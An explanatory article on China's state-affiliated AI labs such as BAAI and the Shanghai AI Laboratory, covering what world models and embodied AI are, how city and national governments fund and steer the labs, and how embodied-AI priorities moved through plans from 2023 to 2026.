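# China's state-affiliated AI labs and the pursuit of AGI through embodied AI and world models

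## What embodied AI and world models are

China's state-affiliated AI laboratories are research bodies that a government founded, funds or supervises. The best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their leaders say that AI must learn to predict and act in the physical world before it can become generally intelligent, and China's national plans now list "embodied AI", roughly AI with a body, as a priority industry. Some observers infer from this that China has a national strategy for building artificial general intelligence. Judging that claim requires some technical terms that are used inconsistently, especially "world model", which means different things to different developers.

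Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, similarly describes the ideal as human-level flexibility in any field and on any task. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean just "general-purpose AI", so its use in an official document does not necessarily mean that the goal is to match human intelligence.

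Embodied AI (具身智能) perceives and acts through a body, usually a robot or vehicle but sometimes a simulated one. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) illustrates what this demands with the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A chatbot can discuss this request, but a robot has to find the cup, grip it firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and carry it across the room.

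### Three prediction problems

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, but it still writes one token at a time.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers typically take a model that already connects images with text and continue its training on recordings of robots at work. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) reports that most such systems now output a short sequence of movements at a time, which keeps the motion coherent and stops small errors from piling up.

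A world model predicts how an environment will change, above all in response to an action. Written side by side, the three problems are:

- Language model: p(next token | earlier tokens)
- VLA: p(action | image, instruction)
- World model: p(s_next | s, a)

The vertical bar means "given". In the last line, s is the present state, a is an action, and s_next is the state that follows. "State" is used as in physics, to mean a full description of every object, position and speed. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from World Labs, the company of Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, points out that a robot never sees the state itself. It gets observations, such as camera frames, and has to estimate the rest.

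BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, gives the example of a person who sees a container about to fall and expects one result if the lid is on and another if it is off (interview with 邱, 2026, *专访智源研究院院长王仲远*).

A language model given the words "the open cup slid off the table and the water" will put a high probability on "spilled". Adding a lid to the sentence shifts the probabilities, because people have written a great deal about lids. The model has real knowledge about cups in general, but that is little help in predicting where a particular cup will be half a second after a gripper touches it. This gap can be hard to see from the model's output. 蒋 describes a 2024 study in which a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. Its training was very narrow, so the result doesn't show what the best current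 models can do, but it does show that a model can predict the next token well with a poor map of the city.

A VLA receives a picture of the cup and the instruction "put the cup on the tray", and outputs a movement of the arm. If its training recordings include people handling open cups carefully, it may well move carefully too, but its output does not include a forecast of a spill. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of these systems, reports the criticism that a VLA learns the meaning of objects from images and text but learns physics only from the robot actions in its training data.

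A world model takes the estimated state (full cup, no lid, two centimetres from the edge) and a proposed action, and predicts the likely next state. Another part of the system has to use that prediction to choose an action.

### How a robot plans with a world model

The planner generates several possible actions, and the world model predicts the outcome of each. The planner scores these outcomes against the goal, and the robot carries out the best action. Sensors then measure what happened, and the cycle repeats from the new state. Engineers call this model predictive control.

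Suppose the robot can grab the cup quickly, which takes two seconds, or grasp it slowly from above, which takes eight. Each second carries a penalty of 1. Dropping the cup carries a penalty of 10 if the cup is closed and the robot only has to pick it up, and 100 if water spills all over the floor. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Cup | Action | Time cost | Predicted chance of a fall | Cost of a fall | Expected cost |
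|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on | Fast grab | 2 | 10% | 10 | 2 + 0.10 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Lid on | Slow grasp | 8 | 1% | 10 | 8 + 0.01 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Lid off | Fast grab | 2 | 10% | 100 | 2 + 0.10 × 100 = 12.0 |
| Lid off | Slow grasp | 8 | 1% | 100 | 8 + 0.01 × 100 = 9.0 |

The robot should grab a container of water quickly if the lid is on and more slowly if it is off. No one has to program a rule about lids, because the robot predicts a different next state in each case and is penalized for spilling water.

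By the same arithmetic, a wrong prediction can lead the planner to choose the worse action. If the world model puts the chance of a fall from the fast grab on the open cup at 5% when it is really 10%, the planner calculates an expected penalty of 7 and picks the fast grab over the slow grasp, which has an expected penalty of 9. The fast grab's true expected penalty is 12.

The best action can also depend on facts the robot can't see. Suppose the open cup is opaque and has an even chance of being empty, in which case the penalty for a fall is only 10. The average penalty for a fall is now 55, so the fast grab averages 7.5 and the slow grasp 8.55. If the robot first spends one second looking inside, it can use the slow grasp on a full cup (9) and the fast grab on an empty one (3). These average 6, and the look adds 1, for a total of 7, which is lower than for either grasp without looking. This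 simple example illustrates a general point in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that some actions are worth taking because of what they reveal.

Real planners have far more than two actions to compare. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version for a robot arm. The user supplies a picture of the goal, say the cup on the tray, and the system converts that picture into a list of numbers, z_g. The planner then samples many sequences of arm movements at random. For each one, the world model P predicts the list of numbers that would describe the scene T steps later, and the score is the distance between that prediction and the goal:

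E(a_1, …, a_T) = ‖P(a_1, …, a_T; present state) − z_g‖

The planner keeps the best sequences of movements, samples new ones close to them, and narrows the search over several rounds. The arm then executes only the first movement of the best sequence before planning again, which limits the effect of predictions that have drifted from reality.

The robot has to wait while all this is computed. Alternatively, the world model can generate practice experience beforehand, and a separate control network can learn from it and later react without searching. The Physical Intelligence Team treats the two approaches as complementary. Searching at the moment of decision lets the robot adapt at once to a new goal, but the model's errors can affect every new search.

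A newer design, the world action model, predicts the future state and the robot's actions together, as a joint distribution p(future, actions | present, instruction). *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) defines it in roughly these terms. Developers usually build one on a video generator, which has already learned a lot about how things move. Hou and colleagues show that the other systems can be derived from this joint distribution. Averaging over the possible futures gives a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which is what a VLA is, while averaging over the actions gives a passive forecast of what will probably happen next.

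A passive forecast is of limited use for controlling a robot. If nearly all the videos in a training set show people picking up cups without mishap, a passive model will forecast a successful pick-up whatever the robot is about to do. Comparing a fast grab with a slow one requires a model that takes the action as an input. Hou and colleagues call it an open question whether a video generator makes a better starting point for robot control than an image-and-text model of the same size.

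### The main families

Engineers disagree most about what the "state" in the formula should consist of. In the interview with 邱, Wang sorts the field into four families.

Pixel-based models, such as OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance, predict the next frames of a video. They have a great advantage in data because the internet holds more video than anyone could use, but the video they generate can look convincing and still be physically wrong. Ren Guanghui, who leads algorithm work at the robot maker AgiBot, described two such errors at a forum transcribed in 虎嗅's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026). An object may stick to a gripper that never closed on it, or a robot may pack something into a box and find it gone when it reopens the box.

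Models built on three-dimensional structure represent the scene's geometry directly. Marble, from World Labs, turns text or images into an environment that people can explore, with solid surfaces that a physics engine can use to compute collisions. In such a model, the table keeps the same shape from every angle. The model would give the cup's exact distance from the edge, but predicting what the water will do takes much more than geometry. Data are also a problem, because three-dimensional scenes with labelled materials and physical properties are far scarcer than video.

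A third approach predicts compressed representations, which are lists of numbers that keep what matters for the task and drop the rest. The best-known examples are the JEPA models that the computer scientist Yann LeCun champions, including V-JEPA 2. Prediction takes less computation when the model skips details such as the wood grain of the table, so a planner can compare more futures. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that a successor, V-JEPA 2.1, has handled reaching, grasping and pick-and-place on a real robot arm. According to 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), LeCun's company AMI Labs released a layered version in October 2026 that raised planning success in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%. However, compression can discard small details that the task depends on. The Physical Intelligence Team lists the contact between gripper and object, thin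 obstacles and slight changes of pose, and a transparent lid could be another example.

Wang's remaining family is language-centred. It includes general models such as Google's Gemini 3, which take in images but reason in words about what happens next. Wang also puts VLAs in this family, which is odd because, by the formulas above, a VLA predicts no future state. Tencent's chief scientist, Zhang Zhengyou, said in July 2026 that this inability to predict is what is wrong with VLAs.

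BAAI has a stake in this classification. It is working on a combination of the language-centred and compressed approaches, and each of the four families is presented with a flaw that such a combination would repair. World Labs, which also has a stake, sorts the field by output: renderers produce images, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. It argues that simulators are the most consequential of these, and it is building towards one. Neither scheme is wrong, and the two are compatible, since one model can be pixel-based in its materials and a renderer in its function.

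### The dispute over the term

The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and uses it to try out actions in advance. *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, brought the term into modern machine learning. It described an AI system that learned to dodge fireballs in a video game by practising inside its own simulation of the game.

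Chang (2026), in *What are AI 'world models'*, observes that the term "world model" was first used in physics simulation and robotics and that a growing number of Chinese companies now apply it more broadly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, thinks it has become a symbol for whatever current AI lacks. Researchers who want a strict definition mostly want to keep video generators from qualifying automatically. For Hou and colleagues, a model that produces plausible footage is a world model only if it captures how the future changes with the robot's actions. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World models*, add a practical test that measures how much a prediction improves the action per unit of computing it uses.

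The disagreement became public at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A Beijing News report, *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？* ("Everyone is talking about world models, but do they mean the same thing?") (韦, 2026), contrasts two speakers at the same forum on 19 July. Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist and vice-president of Nanjing University, said world models for decision-making were still being explored, with prediction errors and the high cost of trial and error unsolved. Fang Han, chief executive of the internet company Kunlun Tech, declared 2026 "year one" of the world model.

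韦 found that almost every company defined the term to fit what it was already doing. Shengshu, which is known for video generation and also builds robot models, wanted one system that combined perception, prediction and action. Zhang Lihua, a Fudan University professor whose company makes physics engines, wanted models to obey physical laws. His laboratory had once trained a robot that performed perfectly in a commercial simulator but failed as soon as the team built it, because the physics engine did not conserve momentum. Other motives were less technical. An investor told the reporter about a robotics company that pitched its practical applications at the start of the year and world models three months later.

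At another forum the same day, six companies, each with a different design, disagreed on substance. Wang Hao, chief technology officer of the start-up X Square Robot, was 90% confident that building an understanding of physics from video alone has serious problems. Shen Yujun of Ant Group's robotics arm expected touch to ultimately distinguish physical world models from video generators. 虎嗅 reported that several speakers wanted to train new base models from scratch on physical data, because the video models they had been borrowing came from the entertainment business and were increasingly closed to outsiders.

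DoNews' *WAIC 2026，世界模型的面貌又清晰了一些* (2026) reported some shift from asking whether a generated world looks real to asking whether the model can predict what an action will do. The second question concerns the narrower sense of "world model", p(s_next | s, a), which is the one that matters for robots. Speakers at WAIC still proposed different ways to measure this ability, including accuracy in predicting the future, performance on what-if questions, and success rates on real machines with little training data. In December 2026, 科技日报 reported that world models still had no accepted benchmark like those for language models, and that preparatory research for a Chinese national standard had begun.

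## How the state founds, funds and steers the labs

BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) are "new-type research and development institutions" (新型研发机构), a category that China created to combine public money with freer hiring and management than its older state institutes allow. The science ministry's 2019 guidance lets such an institution register as a non-profit, a public institution or a company, so the category alone doesn't show who can give it orders.

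Cities took the lead in setting up these labs. According to *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China*, a March 2023 commentary in The Diplomat, China could have built a few national AI labs but instead let rich city governments finance regional ones. Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed BAAI in 2018 and joined leading universities in backing BIGAI in 2020. That same year, Shanghai backed its own laboratory and Shenzhen backed the International Digital Economy Academy.

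| | BAAI | BIGAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2018 | 2020 | July 2020 |
| Government backers | Beijing city government, science ministry | Beijing city government, science ministry | Shanghai city government |
| Legal form | Non-profit | Non-profit | New-type institution, exact registration unclear |
| Leader | Wang Zhongyuan; Zhang Hongjiang was the founder | Zhu Songchun, also the founder | Zhou Bowen, since July 2024 |
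| Staff | About 100 (2023) | No reliable figure | 201 to 500 (undated) |
| Annual budget | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |

The staff numbers are poorly sourced. The Shanghai lab's figure comes from a size bracket on the job board Epicareer. The lab also calls itself a "national-level" institute there, which probably describes its status more than its funding.

BIGAI has the narrowest mission. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it the only Chinese AI lab that openly makes AGI its sole purpose. BIGAI's entry in the World Robot Conference exhibitor list gives its aims as a unified theory, general intelligent agents and the well-being of humanity. In Shanghai, Zhou Bowen also favours building AGI, according to a profile of the lab by MERICS, a German think tank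 on China. But the lab also does much other work, including safety tests and technical standards for language models.

Two other state laboratories, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, are recruiting leading researchers in AI and brain-computer interfaces, according to *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is much older and belongs to the central government. In 2021 its Institute of Automation joined Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan to plan a 通用人工智能 platform. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* translates the term as "general artificial intelligence" and counts the institute as an AGI developer, though "general-purpose AI" would also be a fair translation.

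### The levers of control

Beijing's science and technology commission is officially responsible for setting up, managing and serving new-type institutions, according to its 2025 accounts, 北京市科委、中关村管委会's *2025年度部门决算（公开）*. It also proposes priority fields, organises major research tasks and runs evaluations. A 2022 Shanghai regulation gives the city's science department a similar but vaguer role. The department supports basic AI research and promotes the construction of major innovation bases, according to the law firm Sidley's translation, *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022).

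These powers cover a whole class of institutions. Showing how a government uses them on a particular lab requires more evidence.

**Founding money.** The official descriptions all mention government backing for the labs but give no amounts. The Beijing commission's accounts list 19 subordinate budget units, which do not include BAAI or BIGAI, so city money probably reaches the labs as grants and project funds rather than as operating budgets for subordinate units. The accounts also show about 1.85 billion yuan of spending in 2025, but the figures seem to cover only the committee that runs the Zhongguancun technology park, so the labs could have received more than that.

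**Assigned projects.** Beijing's 2016 rules on project funds define a city project as a task that the commission chooses and assigns to an organisation registered in Beijing. The funds are supposed to follow the priorities of the city's Party committee and government. According to the commission's official explanation, its 2023 revision of the project rules keeps the government as organiser and adds "key project groups", in which city departments, districts and central bodies work on a common goal.

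At least one of the labs clearly does work of this kind. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI lab launches 2025 spring campus recruitment* (2025) advertised posts for researchers to lead or join "major AI research projects and key science and technology projects" in fields including embodied AI. But a job advert doesn't show which projects officials ordered and which ones the researchers came up with. The two can be hard to tell apart even from inside a lab, because researchers who need funding learn to propose what the funder wants.

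*借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* (许强, 丁帅 and 刘政坤, 2025) describes two ways of running Chinese research institutes. The director of a state institute usually works under the leadership of a Party committee, while the director of a non-state one usually answers to a council. BAAI has a chairman as well as a director, which suggests the second arrangement but doesn't show who picks the council. A city that pays for a lab probably has a say in who runs it, but that is an inference, and the people in charge have not had careers as officials. Zhou was chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com. Zhu spent 28 years in the United States and was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China.

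**Computing power.** A lab that can't get chips can't train large models, so anyone who allocates computing power has a strong hold on research. The labs are partly on the supplying side of this. BAAI's Jiuding platform offered 1,000 petaflops in September 2022. If that means 16-bit operations, the usual measure, it equals the rated speed of about 3,200 Nvidia A100 chips. GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026) reports that the Shanghai laboratory and its partners launched a platform in March 2026 to schedule computing power for original research. Public money may well stand behind both, but the idea that officials use chips to steer these three labs remains an inference. (BAAI's supply also depends on Washington, which put it on an export blacklist in March 2025.)

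Beijing's 2020 rules on evaluating project spending require organisations to grade their own projects first. The responsible department and the finance bureau can then carry out their own evaluations, and the results are meant to inform later budgets. That gives a lab with city projects a reason to deliver what it promised. But the rules cover city spending in general, and they aren't evidence that BAAI or BIGAI has ever lost money over a poor grade. In its accounts, the commission also commits to less micromanagement and more autonomy for researchers, alongside the Party's "centralised and unified leadership" of science, so officials could cite the same page to justify either leaving a lab alone or intervening.

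Lab directors also try to steer the state. According to CSET, Zhu has told state bodies that BIGAI is comparable to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Zhu sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) calls BIGAI a flagship of the state-backed pursuit of AGI. BIGAI does have state backing, but Zhu's comparison is a request for money and priority, so it is better evidence of what Zhu wants than of what the leadership has decided.

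### How the labs influence others

BAAI's best-known instrument is its annual conference in Beijing. According to the Beijing Daily article *“北京队”推动AI迈向“物理觉醒”* (2026), Yann LeCun presented a new idea of world models there in 2023, and a year later BAAI named world models as the next generation of large models. The article doesn't claim that the talk caused the decision, but it does show that the conference brings in ideas as well as spreading them. The guests in June 2026 included Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning.

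BAAI also releases models and software for others to use. In 2021 it drew worldwide attention with WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though a model's quality does not rise in proportion to its parameter count. BAAI has also released the BGE models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a search system can match passages by meaning, and FlagAI, a toolkit for training large models, which the Linux Foundation accepted as an early-stage project.

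More recently, BAAI has started to grade other developers' work. It surveyed 102 public benchmarks for robots, world models, self-driving cars and drones, and found them fragmented and too far removed from real use. It also complained that some benchmark builders compete on their own benchmarks. 科技日报 reports that BAAI then launched REAL, its own evaluation system for physical AI, on 24 November 2026, with four leaderboards. BAAI also builds world models, so it has the same conflict of interest.

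Then there are the people. In introducing 邱's interview with Wang, the Chinese business outlet 36Kr lists four company founders who did research at BAAI:

- Tang Jie of Zhipu, which develops language models
- Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which also develops language models
- Liu Zhiyuan of ModelBest, another language-model company
- Wang He of Galbot, which makes robots

The list is impressive for an academy that had about a hundred staff in 2023, but calling the four "alumni" goes a little too far. Researchers at BAAI do not necessarily work there full-time, and several of the four are professors at Tsinghua or Peking University, which could claim them at least as justifiably. The list does show that BAAI brought together people who went on to run some of China's leading AI companies, but not whether those companies would have existed without BAAI.

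### Who built Physis-v0.1

The world model Physis-v0.1, launched on 12 June 2026 at the opening of BAAI's conference, is the clearest example of how hard it is to separate a state lab from the companies around it.

北京日报, whose reporter had visited BAAI on an organised press tour, credited the model to the academy and presented it as a success for the "Beijing team". CGTN (2026), the international arm of the state broadcaster, and the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) also reported that BAAI had released it. In December, however, 科技日报 credited Inverse Matrix (逆矩阵), a start-up that was four months old at the launch, and described BAAI only as the event's host.

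The most detailed account appeared in August, in the newspaper that had credited BAAI in June. 王雪青 and 杨柳 (2026), in *世界模型风起*, write that Inverse Matrix released the model and that BAAI incubated the company. Its founders include two young Peking University researchers, Chen Boyuan (born in 2004) and Ji Jiaming. Chen also heads BAAI's innovation centre for behavioural world models.

Chen's team most likely built Physis, with BAAI as its incubator. BAAI gave Chen a research post and the model its most prominent public platform. It also seems to have lent its brand, since the model's full name is 悟界·Physis-v0.1 and BAAI uses 悟界 ("Wujie") for its own models. 王 and 杨 report that investors kept asking Chen whether the team was really training a base model. The team had to show that a training system built from scratch worked, because a polished demo would not have satisfied them.

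It is less clear who paid. Four months is little time to start a company and train a new kind of model, so some of the work may have begun at BAAI or Peking University before the company existed. According to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), Inverse Matrix received more than $10 million from the venture funds Hillhouse and Yanyuan soon after its founding. A round of more than $100 million became public only in June, so it is unlikely to have paid for much of the first version. Chen credits investors with helping to provide computing power and talent, but gives no breakdown. BAAI may have supplied chips or data, in which case it deserves more of the credit.

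Chen works for both organisations, so each newspaper can defend its version. But listing Physis as a state lab's achievement also credits the lab with the work of a company whose investors include Hillhouse and Ant Group.

### The labs beside private firms

The private firms stand out for their fundraising. 王 and 杨 report that GigaAI (极佳视界), which builds world models and robots, raised about 3.5 billion yuan (roughly $500 million) in three rounds between March and June 2026. Another start-up, the roughly year-old 流形空间, had raised nearly 1 billion yuan in its pre-A rounds. According to figures from the research firm CB Insights, cited by 科技日报, investors worldwide put $7.38 billion into physical AI in the first seven months of 2026, almost twice as much as in all of 2025.

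Without lab budgets, the labs' funding can't be compared directly with that of start-ups, but payroll gives a rough sense of scale. If each of BAAI's 100 staff cost a generous 1 million yuan a year, the payroll would be 100 million yuan, about 3% of what GigaAI raised in three months. The true gap is smaller, since BAAI also has to pay for computing, may have grown since 2023, and gets money every year, while GigaAI's capital may have to last for several. Even so, BAAI would need very large computing grants to match the best-funded start-ups.

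The private money also has some ties to the state. Yanyuan, one of the first investors in Inverse Matrix, belongs to the system that Peking University, a state institution, uses to turn research into companies. The university now runs a joint laboratory with the start-up.

China's state-backed labs are not among the best-funded developers of world models in 2026. MERICS had described them as among the country's AI frontrunners in its profile from around the end of 2024, in contrast to the United States, where it said Big Tech drives AI development. The commentary in The Diplomat had expected the state to incubate major technical advances and private companies to turn them into products. Inverse Matrix partly fits this pattern, but GigaAI fits it poorly because it trains its own base models with investors' money.

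The labs matter more at an earlier stage, when a research direction has no product and few investors. BAAI committed to world models in 2024, two years before the current rush of funding, and Wang expects they may take three years or longer to become useful as robot brains. A non-profit with steady public support can wait that long without revenue.

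## How a national priority becomes a research project

In theory, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders name a priority field, then ministries make policy for it, cities write plans, science departments publish calls for projects, and labs and companies apply. Embodied AI went through these steps, but many of them happened out of order. Beijing's city government was promoting embodied AI in May 2023, almost two years before the premier first included it in the annual Government Work Report. BAAI was also calling world models the next generation of AI before the term appeared in Beijing's robot plans.

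### What each document can compel

National priorities are set at the top by the Party's Central Committee. At its Fourth Plenum in October 2025, the Committee listed embodied AI among a handful of technologies for accelerated development, according to the policy chronology compiled for CSET in *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025). Officials have to take the list seriously because the Party controls their careers. But it doesn't assign tasks to individual labs, so a lab can't fail to carry it out.

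The central government then writes the Party's priorities into a five-year plan. Chinese planners distinguish between "binding" targets, which officials have to meet, and "expected" ones, which they hope the economy will reach. Beijing's digital-economy plan for 2026–2030 labels each target as one or the other. Its limit on the electricity that data centres use for cooling and other overheads is binding, while its goals for economic growth and for 150,000 new patents are only expected.

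Ministries issue both "guiding opinions", which mostly signal what they want, and notices with deadlines. In June 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs industrial policy for robots and AI, issued a notice with the commission that supervises the central government's own companies. Tian reported in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme* that local governments and state-owned companies had until the end of June to submit plans for training robots in real workplaces, and until the end of November to report on progress. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that regions and companies with good results would get favourable treatment in policies, standards and projects. The commission's involvement probably matters a lot, because MIIT doesn't own the factories and power stations where the robots are supposed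 to work. Private start-ups have no duty to respond to the notice, but they have an obvious reason to look for state companies that need robots.

City governments often begin a plan by naming the central document they are carrying out. Beijing's plan for opening up test sites cites a 2025 document from the State Council, China's cabinet, and lists embodied AI among the technologies to test. The neighbouring city of Tianjin opens its 2026–2028 robot plan by citing AI+, the State Council's August 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy and society. Tianjin's plan also names the departments responsible for tasks such as work on robot chips and operating systems, which its science, planning, industry and education departments share.

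Obligations become much more specific in a project call. In an "open competition" (揭榜挂帅), a government publishes a problem and organisations apply to solve it. In one call, Beijing's science and technology commission asks for a subway baggage scanner that detects at least 95% of dangerous items, keeps false alarms to 10%, and takes no more than two seconds per bag. The commission has proposed Nuctech, which makes security scanners, as the winner. Central government calls can work the same way. A national AI call from 2025 requires a training chip that reaches 90% of the speed of leading international chips by 2027.

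Nuctech can fail its test, unlike a city that has promised to "strive for" leadership in robotics. Such a test would be harder to write for a world model because the field has no accepted benchmark.

### From the 2023 measures to the Five-Year Plan

The central government was supporting robots before the current interest in embodied AI. MIIT, the finance ministry and the central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued a robot industry plan in 2016, according to a commentary on the news site 环球网. Beijing's city government instead took up embodied AI through measures to promote 通用人工智能 (AGI or general-purpose AI), published on 30 May 2023, which listed it as one of the "new paths" to explore.

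Beijing opened a humanoid robot innovation centre on 2 November 2023. MIIT explained its guiding opinion on humanoid robots the next day, so the city had clearly started planning the centre without waiting for the opinion. The ministry's first technical priority was a robot "brain" based on large AI models, intended to improve perception, movement control and interaction with people. The centre became a joint national and local body in October 2024.

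Researchers could apply for national funding for embodied AI before the premier first named it in a work report. Hannas and colleagues list a July 2024 MIIT call for projects that mentions embodied intelligence several times in its section on robots. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, invited proposals on how embodied agents make decisions in complex physical environments.

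The city of Beijing released its embodied AI plan for 2025–2027 on 28 February 2025. Five days later, Premier Li Qiang presented the national Government Work Report, which included embodied AI for the first time. Both documents take months to draft, so neither can have inspired the other at such short notice. Hannas and colleagues cite reporting that about ten provinces and cities had put embodied AI or robots into their own work reports. Provinces usually present these in January, so many probably did so before the premier.

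Shanghai also reversed the usual order by opening a call before it published its plan. The city's economy and information commission opened the call in April 2025, and the first item was computing infrastructure for training embodied AI, with datasets and different kinds of humanoid robots. The city published its plan for the industry on 6 August. Yang's *Shanghai unveils roadmap for embodied AI, targets 50b yuan industry by 2027* describes it as a 24-point roadmap. Hannas and colleagues date the plan 2025–2028, but the targets in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025) are for 2027.

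The State Council launched AI+ that same month, and the Party's plenum followed in October. In March 2026 the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for embodied AI to become a new source of economic growth. CGTN's *Robots at work* (2026) adds that the plan lists robotics among eight emerging industries for faster development. The 2026 Government Work Report mentioned embodied AI again, and the NDRC promised training and pilot-production platforms that companies across the country could share, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026).

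By then Beijing's city and district governments had AI policies of their own. 王 (2026) reports that three city departments wrote a local "AI+" plan in July 2024 to carry out the 2023 measures, and that the city launched another AI plan in January 2026, aiming for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan within two years. Haidian, the district that is home to many of Beijing's universities, announced an embodied AI plan in April 2024. *到2027年,北京亦庄将能量产万台具身智能机器人* (青云, 2025) reports that Beijing E-Town, an industrial zone in the south-east of the city, promised in February 2025 to generate demand for 10,000 robots over two years, including more than 1,000 humanoids. That promise may have helped robot makers more than another list of research priorities would have.

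The two Beijing robot plans and the Shanghai one set these main targets:

| | Beijing, February 2025 | Shanghai, August 2025 | Beijing, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Companies | 50 core companies | 100 leading companies | 5 world-class and 10 nationally leading humanoid makers |
| Robots | More than 10,000 produced in total | 100 globally competitive products | Capacity to make 200,000 a year |
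| Uses | 100 large-scale applications | 100 application scenarios | 50 model applications |
| Size of industry | 100-billion-yuan cluster | Core output above 50 billion yuan | No target in yuan |
| Technology | 100 key technologies and 10 internationally leading products | Breakthroughs in models and algorithms | 1 million hours of robot data and 50,000 petaflops of computing |

A city can count robots, but it has a lot of freedom in deciding what qualifies as one "key technology", so it would be surprising if Beijing announced in 2027 that it had missed its target for them. The target of 10,000 robots is also ambiguous. Hannas and colleagues describe it as deployment, whereas the text reproduced by ijiwei, a technology news site, refers to total production, which would include unsold robots.

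The 100-billion-yuan target is harder to meet just by choosing favorable definitions. Beijing Daily put the city's humanoid robot industry at less than 10 billion yuan in 2025. Embodied AI also includes other robots and vehicles, so the industry may not have to grow tenfold, but it still has to grow a lot. 中国电子报 noted that Beijing also wanted the supply chain to be largely domestic by 2027.

### Beijing's November 2026 plan

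Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published a new plan for the embodied AI robot industry on 11 November 2026. Its official number is 京经信发〔2026〕54号, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. The first of its 19 items supports three technical approaches and combinations of them: vision-language-action models (VLAs), world models, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and error by rewarding success.

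The three routes can be combined. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to improve a VLA, and the robot can do its trial and error inside a world model, where it won't damage real objects. Because the sentence names all three, officials don't have to guess which will work best. It also commits them to very little, since it assigns no money to any of the three.

The item also calls for models that give a robot a "brain" able to understand physical constraints and recognise gestures and facial expressions as instructions. The robot's "cerebellum", which controls movement, should work quickly, precisely and reliably on many tasks, and its skills should transfer to other robot bodies. Another item supports research on the basic architecture of embodied models. The bureau also wants universities and research institutes in Beijing to set up 100 robot research teams and work with local companies.

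The promise of computing power may matter most to labs. The new clusters' 50,000 petaflops would be 50 times what BAAI's Jiuding platform offered in 2022, if both figures count the same kind of operation. But the bureau would pair major embodied AI companies with the organisations that build the clusters, so a non-profit lab may not get a share.

The plan can't compel much by itself. Its usual verbs are "support", "promote" and "explore", and it introduces its headline targets with "strive to". It names no lab, cites neither AI+ nor any other central document as its basis, and, unlike Tianjin's plan, doesn't divide the tasks among departments. The bureau promises a special support policy, more funding, and help with residence permits and housing for people with scarce skills, but all of these need further decisions. The plan expires on 31 December 2028.

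### Who received the world-model simulation platform?

Tracing a priority to a particular lab can be difficult. One example is the platform for world-model simulation in Beijing's 2025 plan.

In a drafting note for the plan, the city's science and technology commission wrote that existing simulation platforms for embodied AI lacked physical realism and could not predict. The commission also listed a shortage of data and of places to test robots. It argued that the government should support shared platforms because these problems affected the whole industry. This is a fairly ordinary case for public spending. A company that pays for a good simulator and shares it helps its competitors, but if every company builds its own, the industry pays for the same work many times.

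In its consultation draft, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, the commission turned the complaint into the seventh of 17 tasks, "build an embodied AI world model". Researchers were to start from a next-generation video generator, make it controllable and interactive, and build in physical laws and common sense. The model should also generate "4D" scenes, which are three-dimensional and change over time. According to the draft, robots could use the model to predict future states before choosing an action, and developers could use it to generate synthetic training data, reducing their need for recordings from real robots.

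The draft plan therefore treated the world model as infrastructure, putting it in the same group of tasks as a dataset, a pilot-production platform and a test site. It listed the tasks for the robot's "brain" separately, although those also included predicting future states. By November 2026 the city listed world models alongside VLAs as a way to build the robot's own intelligence. Officials had either changed their minds about what a world model was for or, more likely, followed the companies that had started putting world models into robots.

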